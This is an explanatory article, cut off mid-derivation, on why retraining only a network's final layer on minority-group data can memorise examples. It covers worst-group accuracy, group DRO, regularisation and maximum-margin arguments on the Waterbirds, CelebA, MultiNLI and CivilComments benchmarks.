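# Why retraining only the final layer on minority-group data can overfit

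## The final layer, minority groups and what it means to memorise an example

Final-layer retraining is a way to fix a neural network that classifies well on average but badly on some rare kind of input. It freezes every layer except the last, which is fitted again on data rich in the rare kind. The method takes little compute and often works. When it fails, one possible cause is memorisation, in which the network has stored quirks of individual rare examples and the new last layer uses those quirks to classify them correctly. This does not help it classify new examples of the same kind.

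The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset used to train networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. The background therefore predicts the label almost as well as the bird does, and a network with ordinary training learns to rely on it. It will often label a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird. Suppose someone gathers the photographs in which bird and background disagree, adds an equal number of ordinary ones, and refits the final layer on them. Whether the network then classifies a new photograph of a gull in a forest correctly depends on whether the new layer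 learned to use the bird's features or memorised the photographs it was fitted on.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Each example has a label *y* and a distracting attribute *s*, which in Waterbirds is the background. Each pair (*y*, *s*) defines a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. The bird is the core feature because it determines the label in every group. The background is a spurious feature because it goes with the label in most training examples but doesn't determine it. Groups that break this association are called minority groups because they are usually rare in the training data.

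Average accuracy hides what happens to them. A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training set right and every minority photograph wrong. Researchers therefore report the accuracy on whichever group comes out worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of Acc(*g*)

where Acc(*g*) is the share of test examples in group *g* that the model labels correctly. The background-only classifier scores zero.

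Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) because it minimises the average loss over the training set, and a group making up 1% of the data has little effect on that average. Newer and larger models still have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured 74.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a standard image network trained with ERM. CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, got 31.5% without any training on the dataset. Qwen3-VL, a much more recent vision-language model, got 70.6%, even when prompted to ignore the background.

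### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on final-layer retraining comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the input is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither. The spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never" in the second sentence, which are correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is any mention of a demographic identity, such as gender, race or religion. The group sizes below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

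| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond, woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | not blond, man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | blond, woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
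| | blond, man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| | neither, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | neither, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |
| CivilComments | not toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 | 74,780 |
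| | not toxic, identity | 90,337 | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 2,944 | 8,769 |

Waterbirds is the only one of these datasets whose validation and test sets have a different make-up from its training set. Within each kind of bird, half the validation photographs show land and half show water. Refitting a layer on the validation set therefore provides better group balance as well as new photographs. Because the test set is balanced in the same way, most papers compute average accuracy on Waterbirds by weighting each group by its share of the training set, which gives a higher average than a plain count would. The dataset also contains some wrong labels, which researchers generally leave in to keep their results comparable, and a mislabelled bird is hard to fit except by memorising it.

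CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. In CivilComments, "minority" is a loose term, because non-toxic comments that mention an identity go against the association between identity mentions and toxicity but still make up a third of the training data. Some papers score CivilComments on 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of a label with a specific identity, so their results can't be compared with results for the four groups above.

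### Features and the final layer

A deep classifier falls naturally into two parts. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, write the model as *m* = *h* ∘ *e*. The feature extractor *e* is everything up to the last layer; it turns an input *x* into a vector *z* = *e*(*x*), the final-layer features. In ResNet-50, the image network used in most of this work, *z* has 2,048 entries. The head *h* is the final layer, and it is linear. For two classes it computes a single score, the logit, and turns it into a probability:

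P(waterbird | *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*z* + *b*)))

Here *w* holds one weight per feature and *b* is a constant. Final-layer retraining throws away the old *w* and *b*, keeps *e* fixed, and looks for new values that minimise the loss on the retraining set. With labels coded as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, that loss is

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w*·*z*ᵢ + *b*)))

usually with a penalty on large weights. Since *e* no longer changes, a computer can work out every *z*ᵢ once and store it. What remains is a table of numbers with a label on each row and a linear model to fit to it, which is exactly logistic regression, a method far older than deep learning. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe the second stage in just those terms. The loss is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and results about linear classifiers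 apply to it directly.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the new layer can only reweight the 2,048 numbers it receives. If the extractor has not kept the information that distinguishes a gull from a crow, no choice of *w* can recover it.

### Why anyone expected the final layer to be enough

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) gave good evidence in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the extractor had kept the information about the bird. They regenerated Waterbirds with every bird both on its scene and on plain grey, trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the pictures with scenes, and tested it on both versions. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the scenes and 93.7% on grey. When they removed every minority photograph from the training data, so that the background always matched the label, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% with the scenes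 but was still 94% on grey. A network trained only on grey pictures reached 95.5%.

The experiment also works in reverse. When the task was to name the background, with the bird as the distraction, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on full pictures and 93.1% on pictures with the birds removed. The network learned both features whichever one it was supposed to use, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to backgrounds.

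These comparisons make the network look somewhat better than it is. With the backgrounds gone, the groups differ only in the type of bird, so 93.7% is the worse of two accuracies, while 73.8% is the worst of four. The network trained on grey pictures scored just 75.2% on full ones, although it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds. Some of the difficulty with full pictures must therefore come from clutter that was absent from its training pictures.

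A bigger reservation is that the networks learned much of what they encode about birds before training on Waterbirds, because they started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a final layer to ImageNet features without training the extractor further, they reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. When they started from random weights and trained on Waterbirds alone, they reached 53.9% after refitting. The extractor had therefore learned features that identify the bird, but the 4,795 Waterbirds training photographs would not have been enough to teach it those features. CelebA is far larger and depends less on ImageNet pretraining, and refitting gave 85.0% there without it.

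Although the features contain information about the bird, a linear layer may not be able to extract it. But Kirichenko and colleagues also observed that the logit for a full picture was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions reach the final layer more or less separately and the layer adds them up, new weights should be able to reduce the background's contribution and keep the bird's. Their method for doing this, deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits the layer on a subsample with equally many examples from each group.

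Izmailov and colleagues compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the whole network to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. On Waterbirds, ERM had 68.8% worst-group accuracy and group DRO had 90.6%. With a new final layer, the ERM network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90%. Nearly all of group DRO's advantage had come from how the final layer weighted the features, which is a strong reason to leave the rest of the network unchanged.

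There was already a known exception to this expectation. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested composite images with a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in every training example, the refitted final layer did not identify the vehicle with high accuracy. Refitting requires the learned features to represent the core feature in a usable form, and a simple enough shortcut can prevent that.

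### What memorising means, and where it can happen

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the idea of memorising a label a formal definition. For a training algorithm *A*, a dataset *S* and its *i*-th example,

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ] with *h* trained on *S* − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ] with *h* trained on *S* without example *i*

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training. A value near 1 means the model gets the example right if it trained on it and wrong otherwise.

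*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimates that measuring memorisation directly with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs for every example, or about a hundred runs each for a precision of 0.1. Experimenters mostly use the gap between training and test accuracy instead. Feldman showed that the average memorisation value equals this gap in expectation, and the same reasoning should hold approximately within a single group. In the 2019 Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, for instance, an ERM network classified 100% of its worst group correctly in training and 60.0% in testing. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, define memorisation as success on minority examples in training that does not carry over to the test set.

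Memorisation in Feldman's sense is not always harmful. He argues that a lone example of a rare type is often worth memorising, because others of its type will turn up later. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* found evidence for this. In its experiments, 1,462 test examples, 2.92% of the test set, depended noticeably on memorised training examples, most of them on just one. If one gull in a bamboo forest taught a network to recognise other gulls in bamboo forests, the formula would count that gull as memorised, even though memorising it helped. From here on, "memorisation" means only the narrower kind that causes the trouble with final-layer retraining, in which the model fits an example through details peculiar to it and gets no better at recognising similar new examples.

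Minority examples are especially prone to being memorised. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) models each input as a combination of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise unique to that example. In its illustration, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The model learns to use the ground first, because it is easy to learn and gives the right label for most pictures. It can then fit the exceptions either by learning what the animals look like or by using the noise in each picture. Once the noise has brought the training loss to zero, training no longer pushes the model to learn what the animals look like.

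In a network whose final layer someone has refitted, this can happen in two places.

Memorisation can happen in the frozen features. The extractor was originally trained on data that included the 56 waterbirds on land, and its earlier layers may have adjusted to give those photographs feature vectors that are easy to classify. New photographs of waterbirds on land would not benefit from this adjustment, so the refitted layer would learn a boundary from vectors unlike those it will be used on. Kirichenko et al. plotted the features and found such a shift between training and test data for minority groups that were in the extractor's training data, but not for those that were left out. You et al. traced memorisation to a small set of units in the network, which also suggests that it happens in the features.

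Memorisation can also happen in the new final layer, on top of features that contain no trace of the individual examples. DFR on Waterbirds fits 2,048 weights to about 500 photographs. A linear boundary in *d* dimensions can separate any *d* + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled, so a layer of that size could fit those photographs perfectly even with random labels. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) isolates this case using a linear model with "noise features" that are useful only for memorising examples.

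The choice of retraining set mostly determines whether the experiments below test memorising by the new final layer or by the feature extractor. If the retraining examples are held-out data, the extractor never saw them, so any memorising must happen in the new layer. If they come from the training set but far outnumber the features, the layer has little room to memorise by itself, and the features are the more likely source. A balanced subsample of the CelebA training set has 5,548 examples, which makes it a fair test of the features. A balanced subsample of the Waterbirds training set has only 224, all of which the extractor has already seen, so a poor result there could come from either the layer or the features.

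## Group DRO on networks that fit their training data perfectly

Group DRO is an extreme form of giving rare groups more weight during training. To keep a network from performing poorly on them, it minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that it made almost no difference on two of their three datasets when the networks were large enough to fit every training example. It worked well on all three only when they kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. Their explanation is about whole networks, but most of it also applies to a retrained final layer.

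### The worst-group objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) considers a set of distributions that the model might be applied to after training and minimises the loss on the worst of them, whereas ERM minimises the average loss on the training data. If the set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the worst one may never occur in practice, and guarding against it makes the model needlessly pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues used a narrower set containing only mixtures of known groups.

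Write *L*_g(θ) for the average loss on group *g* of a network with weights θ. A mixture gives each of the *m* groups a share *q*_g, where the shares are non-negative and add up to one. Group DRO then solves

min over θ of max over *q* of Σ_g *q*_g *L*_g(θ)

The inner maximum is simpler than it looks. For a fixed network the group losses are just numbers, and a weighted average of numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. Suppose the losses on the four Waterbirds groups are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5. An even mixture has a loss of 0.525. Moving any share to the last group raises the loss, and the highest value, 1.5, comes from a "mixture" consisting of that group alone. (In geometric terms, the possible shares form a simplex, a linear function on a simplex is largest at a corner, and each corner is one group.) The objective therefore reduces to

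min over θ of max over *g* of *L*_g(θ)

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time, because the network never receives the label as an input. It can still help when the labels are imperfect. In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the right groups and 37.8% for ERM.

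Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss on the training examples. If a group's test loss is much higher than its training loss, nothing in the objective would reduce the difference.

### How the algorithm works

Computing the loss of every group before each update would be slow on a large dataset. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a running weight *q*_g for each group and updates the weights and the network together:

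1. Pick one of the *m* groups at random, each with equal probability, and draw an example (*x*, *y*) from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the network's current loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ *q*_g ∇ℓ.

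Suppose all four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and the sampled example is a waterbird on land with a loss of 3. Its group's weight is multiplied by exp(0.3), or about 1.35. After dividing all four weights by their sum, that group has a weight of about 0.31 and the other three have about 0.23 each. A group that keeps producing high losses gains weight each time one of its examples is sampled, and its examples then change the network's parameters more.

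An earlier algorithm for group DRO put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They updated the group weights gradually instead, and proved that, for a convex loss, the worst-group loss of the average of the networks over *T* steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√*T*. The proof doesn't cover their own experiments, because the loss of a deep network isn't convex, but it does cover a linear layer on frozen features, provided the layer's weights stay bounded. Tracking the group weights adds less than 5% to the running time.

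Suppose the network already fits the example. The loss is then close to zero, so step 2 multiplies the group's weight by about exp(0) = 1, which barely changes it. The gradient in step 4 is also close to zero, so the network barely changes either.

### Why zero training loss leaves nothing to correct

A network that ERM has trained to zero loss is already optimal for group DRO, whatever algorithm is used. A loss such as the logistic loss is never negative, so if its average over the training set is zero, it is zero on every example. The average loss in each group is then also zero, and so is the maximum over groups, which is the lowest value the group DRO objective can take.

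The training loss of a real network gets close to zero without reaching it. If the average loss is ε and a group makes up a fraction *p* of the training set, that group's average loss is at most ε/*p*. Waterbirds on land are 56 of 4,795 training photographs, so their loss could be as much as 86 times the average. The argument holds only if the average loss is still small when multiplied by 86, which is plausible for a network that has trained for hundreds of epochs (passes through the data) after it stopped making mistakes on the training set.

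Sagawa and colleagues checked whether networks reach this state under ordinary settings. They trained ResNet-50 from pretrained weights on Waterbirds for 300 epochs and on CelebA for 50, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI for 20. They tuned the learning rate for ERM and reused it for group DRO. The ERM networks reached at least 99.9% worst-group training accuracy on all three datasets, but they generalised poorly to the rare groups. Worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI, while average test accuracy was 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5%. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) report the same pattern on CelebA, where worst-group test accuracy under ERM levels off at around 45%, far below its training value. They link the gap to memorisation.

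Group DRO also fitted the training data almost perfectly. Its worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as ERM's, and on MultiNLI it was 66.4%, less than a point above ERM's. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO reached 76.9%, almost 17 points above ERM, even though both networks classified every training photograph correctly. Sagawa and colleagues summarise all three results as showing no improvement, which doesn't fit their Waterbirds figure.

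The exception limits what follows from the argument but doesn't refute it. Many different networks have a training loss near zero, and some do better than others on new photographs. Early in training, before the losses vanish, group DRO gives the minority photographs more influence over what the network learns, and on Waterbirds some of that early effect seems to have lasted. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that the effect disappears in linear models and extremely wide networks. Under certain conditions, group DRO and ERM converge to nearly the same model in both cases. *Contextures* (2025) extends such results to momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, as long as the training loss goes to zero. Real image networks are not that wide, and their features change during training, so the two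 methods can still produce different results, as they did on Waterbirds.

### Stopping the network from fitting everything

If the problem is that the training loss vanishes, group DRO should have an effect when the loss stays above zero. Sagawa and colleagues kept it above zero in two ways, by using a much stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and by stopping training early. For ResNet-50, they raised the penalty coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. With early stopping, they trained the image networks for one epoch and BERT for three. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

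| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
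| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, the strong penalty lowered group DRO's worst-group training accuracy by less than seven points and more than doubled its worst-group test accuracy. Average test accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.7% without the penalty to 93.5% with it.

The ERM columns show that regularisation (any measure that limits how closely a network fits its training data) doesn't fix poor worst-group accuracy by itself. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that can't fit every training example has to get some wrong, and errors on the 56 waterbirds on land raise the average loss the least. Under group DRO, those errors would dominate the loss. The choice of objective therefore matters once a network is regularised, and group DRO is then the better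 objective for rare groups.

The drop from 60.0% to 21.3% also suggests that the unregularised ERM network had done more than memorise its minority photographs. If fitting them hadn't helped it classify new ones, then fitting them less closely should have lowered test accuracy only slightly. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the learning rate also changed. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty, they had to lower the learning rate a hundredfold on Waterbirds and tenfold on CelebA, because the penalty interacts with batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside ResNet-50.

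In the early-stopping rows, several test figures are higher than the training figures beside them. This may be because the training figures are averaged over an epoch during which the network was still improving. Either way, the training figures are a poor guide to how closely the finished network fits its training data.

The L2 penalty didn't help on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.01 to 10 on BERT, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than with no penalty. Early stopping did help, raising group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, while ERM stayed at 66.0%. So in general, the harm to rare groups has more to do with how far training goes in fitting the data than with large weights.

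Zhai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that for very wide networks with a squared loss, a penalty makes little difference unless it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the regularised network's training loss still falls below a small ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε. They illustrated this with a linear model of 784 weights and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all fitted the images and arrived at the same weights. With a penalty of 10, the training losses stayed above zero and the three solutions differed. The theorem assumes very long training, so it doesn't apply to early stopping.

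### Allowing for the size of each group

Even with a strong penalty, some groups generalise much worse than others. In the regularised group DRO network on Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower at test than in training. For the largest group the difference was 1.0 point. Making the training losses equal therefore leaves the test losses unequal, and Sagawa and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

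min over θ of max over *g* of [*L*_g(θ) + *C*/√*n*_g]

Here *n*_g is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant that the experimenter tunes. The correction takes its form from standard generalisation bounds, in which the gap between training and test loss typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a related bound for group DRO with a hyperparameter tuned on validation data. The size of the smallest group in the training set and the size of the smallest group in the validation set both limit that guarantee.

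On Waterbirds the best value was *C* = 2. The correction is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the two groups count as equally bad when the small group's training loss is about 0.23 lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With *C* = 4 the correction was too large, and the model did worse on landbirds on land. On CelebA worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of two photographs if the worst group was the 180 blond men.

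The same correction would not affect ERM, since adding a constant to the average loss doesn't change which network minimises it. It also doesn't solve group DRO's zero-loss problem. The corrected objective can never fall below *C*/√*n* for the smallest group, and a network with zero training loss attains exactly that value, so the correction needs regularisation to have any effect.

Sagawa and colleagues also asked whether group DRO had any advantage over the simpler method of showing the network equally many examples from each group. They tuned both methods, and ERM, over the same penalties and stopping times.

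| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, most of the improvement over ERM came from balancing the groups, and the size correction helped group DRO further. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suspected that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and equal sampling corrects only for size.

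All of these figures depended on a validation set with enough minority examples to choose the penalty and the stopping time. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced and has enough, but Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning would be noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training set.

### Newer evidence on overfitting

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained small image networks from scratch on 800 images, including eight from each minority group. The tasks included recognising smiles in portraits with a misleading watermark and detecting cancer in tissue samples whose colour depended on the hospital. The ERM networks often classified the minority training images perfectly, yet worst-group test accuracy was below 10% in several cases. Eight examples are evidently few enough for a network to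 memorise while still relying on the watermark.

Delzer and Bender then applied group DRO to these finished networks instead of training new ones. This is close to the situation in the zero-loss argument, where group DRO should have little left to correct because the network already fits its minority images closely. They used strong weight decay, which works much like an L2 penalty, and within the range of 0.01 to 1.0, a value of 0.1 generally gave the best results. Validation accuracy typically peaked only after several hundred epochs. But the validation set held two examples of each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the choice of when to stop training must have been partly luck.

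Delzer and Bender also applied DFR to the same networks. Unlike group DRO, which changed every layer, DFR refitted only the last one, usually on 32 images from the network's training data. Both methods generally did worse than methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that reusing training images probably made DFR less effective, so their results aren't a fair test of DFR on held-out data.

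When groups are very small, group DRO can also concentrate too much weight on one of them. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies group DRO to lung scans, where the smallest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has only five training cases. It describes how almost all the weight can end up on a single hard group when the dataset is small and the step size for the group weights is large. Training then amounts to fitting a handful of scans, which a large network can easily memorise. To counter this, the paper proposes a penalty that pulls the group weights back towards equality.

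It is less clear whether overfitting also limits group DRO in large language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians, with nine kinds of communication as the groups. Unlike in Waterbirds, these groups are kinds of label, with no separate distracting attribute. Standard group DRO lowered the main labelling score by an average of 1.9 points on the models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and raised it by 0.8 points on the 70-billion-parameter model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, however, the average validation loss across groups fell from 0.328 to 0.301 even though the labelling score got worse. If group DRO had just memorised the training messages, validation loss should have gone up. Fodeh and colleagues blame the fall in score on standard group DRO noisily spreading weight over groups that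 aren't persistently hard.

Fodeh and colleagues' own variant smooths the group losses over time and gives extra weight only to groups that stay hard. It also benefited from regularisation. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered validation loss in all nine groups and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from about 0.12 to 0.08. They interpret this as a sign of less memorisation, in line with the 2019 results. They may well be right, but lower validation loss alone doesn't establish it, since weight decay can help for other reasons.

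### From whole networks to the final layer

Sagawa and colleagues trained every layer, so their results can't simply be transferred to a network whose features are frozen. What does transfer is the zero-loss argument, on one condition: the frozen features must separate the retraining examples. That means that some weights *w* and constant *b* classify all of them correctly, so that *y*ᵢ(*w*·*z*ᵢ + *b*) is at least some positive number γ for every example. Multiply *w* and *b* by a factor *k*. The boundary stays where it was, but every example's logistic loss is now at most

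log(1 + exp(−*k*γ))

With γ = 1, this bound is 0.31 for *k* = 1 and 0.007 for *k* = 5, and it goes to zero as *k* grows. The bound holds for every example, including those in the worst group, so group DRO on the final layer then has as little to correct as it had on the whole network.

The final layer can easily fit the retraining data perfectly. A balanced subsample of the CelebA validation set has 728 photographs, 182 from each group, and ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each, so a separating boundary almost certainly exists whatever the labels. If the retraining examples come from the original training set and the network has 100% training accuracy, its existing final layer already classifies any subset of them correctly from the frozen features, regardless of the subset's size or balance. Separation becomes doubtful only when the examples are new and outnumber the features, and a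 worst-group objective could still make a difference in that case.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex and the model's parameters are bounded, some fixed weighting of the data has the group DRO solution among its minimisers. They also gave a counterexample for non-convex losses. Retraining the final layer of a frozen network is normally a convex problem. Group DRO is therefore one way to find good group weights there, but it can't produce a final layer that fixed weights couldn't.

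The effect of regularisation is harder to predict. In the 2019 experiments, the penalty acted on all the layers while the features were still changing, so it may have helped by improving those features. A penalty on a retrained final layer can only change how that layer combines the features it receives. Izmailov and colleagues' comparison gives some reason for optimism, because an ERM network with a new final layer matched group DRO on Waterbirds. But they used a group-balanced retraining set, and the zero-loss argument doesn't determine which of the many separating boundaries a new layer will learn.

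## Why a linear classifier on fixed features memorises the minority

Many boundaries can fit a retraining set perfectly, but some classify new minority examples far better than others. With enough time, training on the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin. If the set has many majority examples and few minority ones, the classifier with that boundary can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions.

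### Memorising on top of frozen features

Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and Liang tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They passed the Waterbirds photographs through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and kept its final-layer features fixed. They multiplied each feature vector by a random matrix, set the negative entries to zero, and fitted a logistic regression to the results with almost no penalty on large weights. Each row of the matrix is one random projection and gives the classifier one more weight to adjust, and they varied the number of projections from 1 to 10,000. They also divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training set so that all four groups counted equally.

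The best classifier by worst-group error (100% minus worst-group accuracy) had only 90 projections. Its worst-group error was 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. Classifiers large enough to fit every training photograph had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%. They did worst on waterbirds on land, the smallest group, although they classified all 56 of its training photographs correctly. Average test error improved as the classifiers grew, so selecting on average error alone would have led to a large one.

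The ResNet-18 had not trained on Waterbirds and the matrix was random, so the memorising must have happened in the linear classifier.

Lack of capacity can't be the reason either. As Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues point out, a large classifier could use the same general patterns as the small one and memorise only the photographs that those patterns misclassify, but training led to a different solution.

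To find out which properties of the data matter, they repeated the experiment on 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of them from majority groups, each with 100 core features and 100 much less noisy spurious features. Larger classifiers again did worse, with worst-group error rising from 28.5% for the best small classifier to around 55% for the largest ones, where it levelled off. Larger classifiers no longer did worse when the spurious features were replaced with pure noise, when the groups were the same size, or when the spurious features were noisier than the core ones.

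### A model with separate features for memorising

Random projections are hard to analyse, so the 2020 theory uses a simpler linear model. Each example has a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, both either +1 or −1. In the majority groups *a* = *y*, and in the minority groups *a* = −*y*. The classifier receives three kinds of features:

*x*_core ~ Normal(*y*, σ²_core)

*x*_spu ~ Normal(*a*, σ²_spu)

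*x*_noise ~ Normal(0, σ²_noise/*N*) in each of *N* entries

In Waterbirds, the first feature corresponds to an imprecise measurement of the bird and the second to a measurement of the background. The noise features contain no information about either. Dividing their variance by *N* keeps the squared length of each noise vector close to σ²_noise, however many entries it has.

These noise features are what the classifier can use to memorise. When *N* is very large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. A classifier can therefore add a multiple of one training example's noise vector to its weights, which changes the score of that example and leaves practically every other score alone, including the scores of new examples. The noise part of the weights can always take the form

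*w*_noise = Σᵢ αᵢ *x*_noise,ᵢ

and the definition of memorising follows from it: the classifier memorises example *i* if |αᵢ| ≥ γ²/σ²_noise, for a chosen constant γ. The proof sets γ² to 0.9. Since αᵢ changes the example's score by about αᵢσ²_noise, a memorised example is one whose score the noise features shift by at least 0.9, when a score of 1 on the correct side is all that the classifier needs.

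Real final-layer features aren't sorted into these three kinds. But in simulations, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that large models with features sorted this way had almost the same worst-group error as large random-projection models. The two types of model differed only when they were small.

### Why reweighting ends at the same classifier

When the training data are separable, the maximum-margin classifier is the weight vector of length 1 whose smallest margin *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ) is as large as possible. An equivalent description is easier to work with. It is the direction of the solution to

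minimise ‖*w*‖² subject to *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

In other words, it is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

Nothing in this problem refers to how heavily the loss weights each example. To see why the weights drop out, suppose an example has margin *m* and its loss has weight *v*. Multiplying the classifier by a large factor *k* brings the logistic loss close to exp(−*km*), so the weighted loss is about

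*v* exp(−*km*) = exp(−(*km* − ln *v*))

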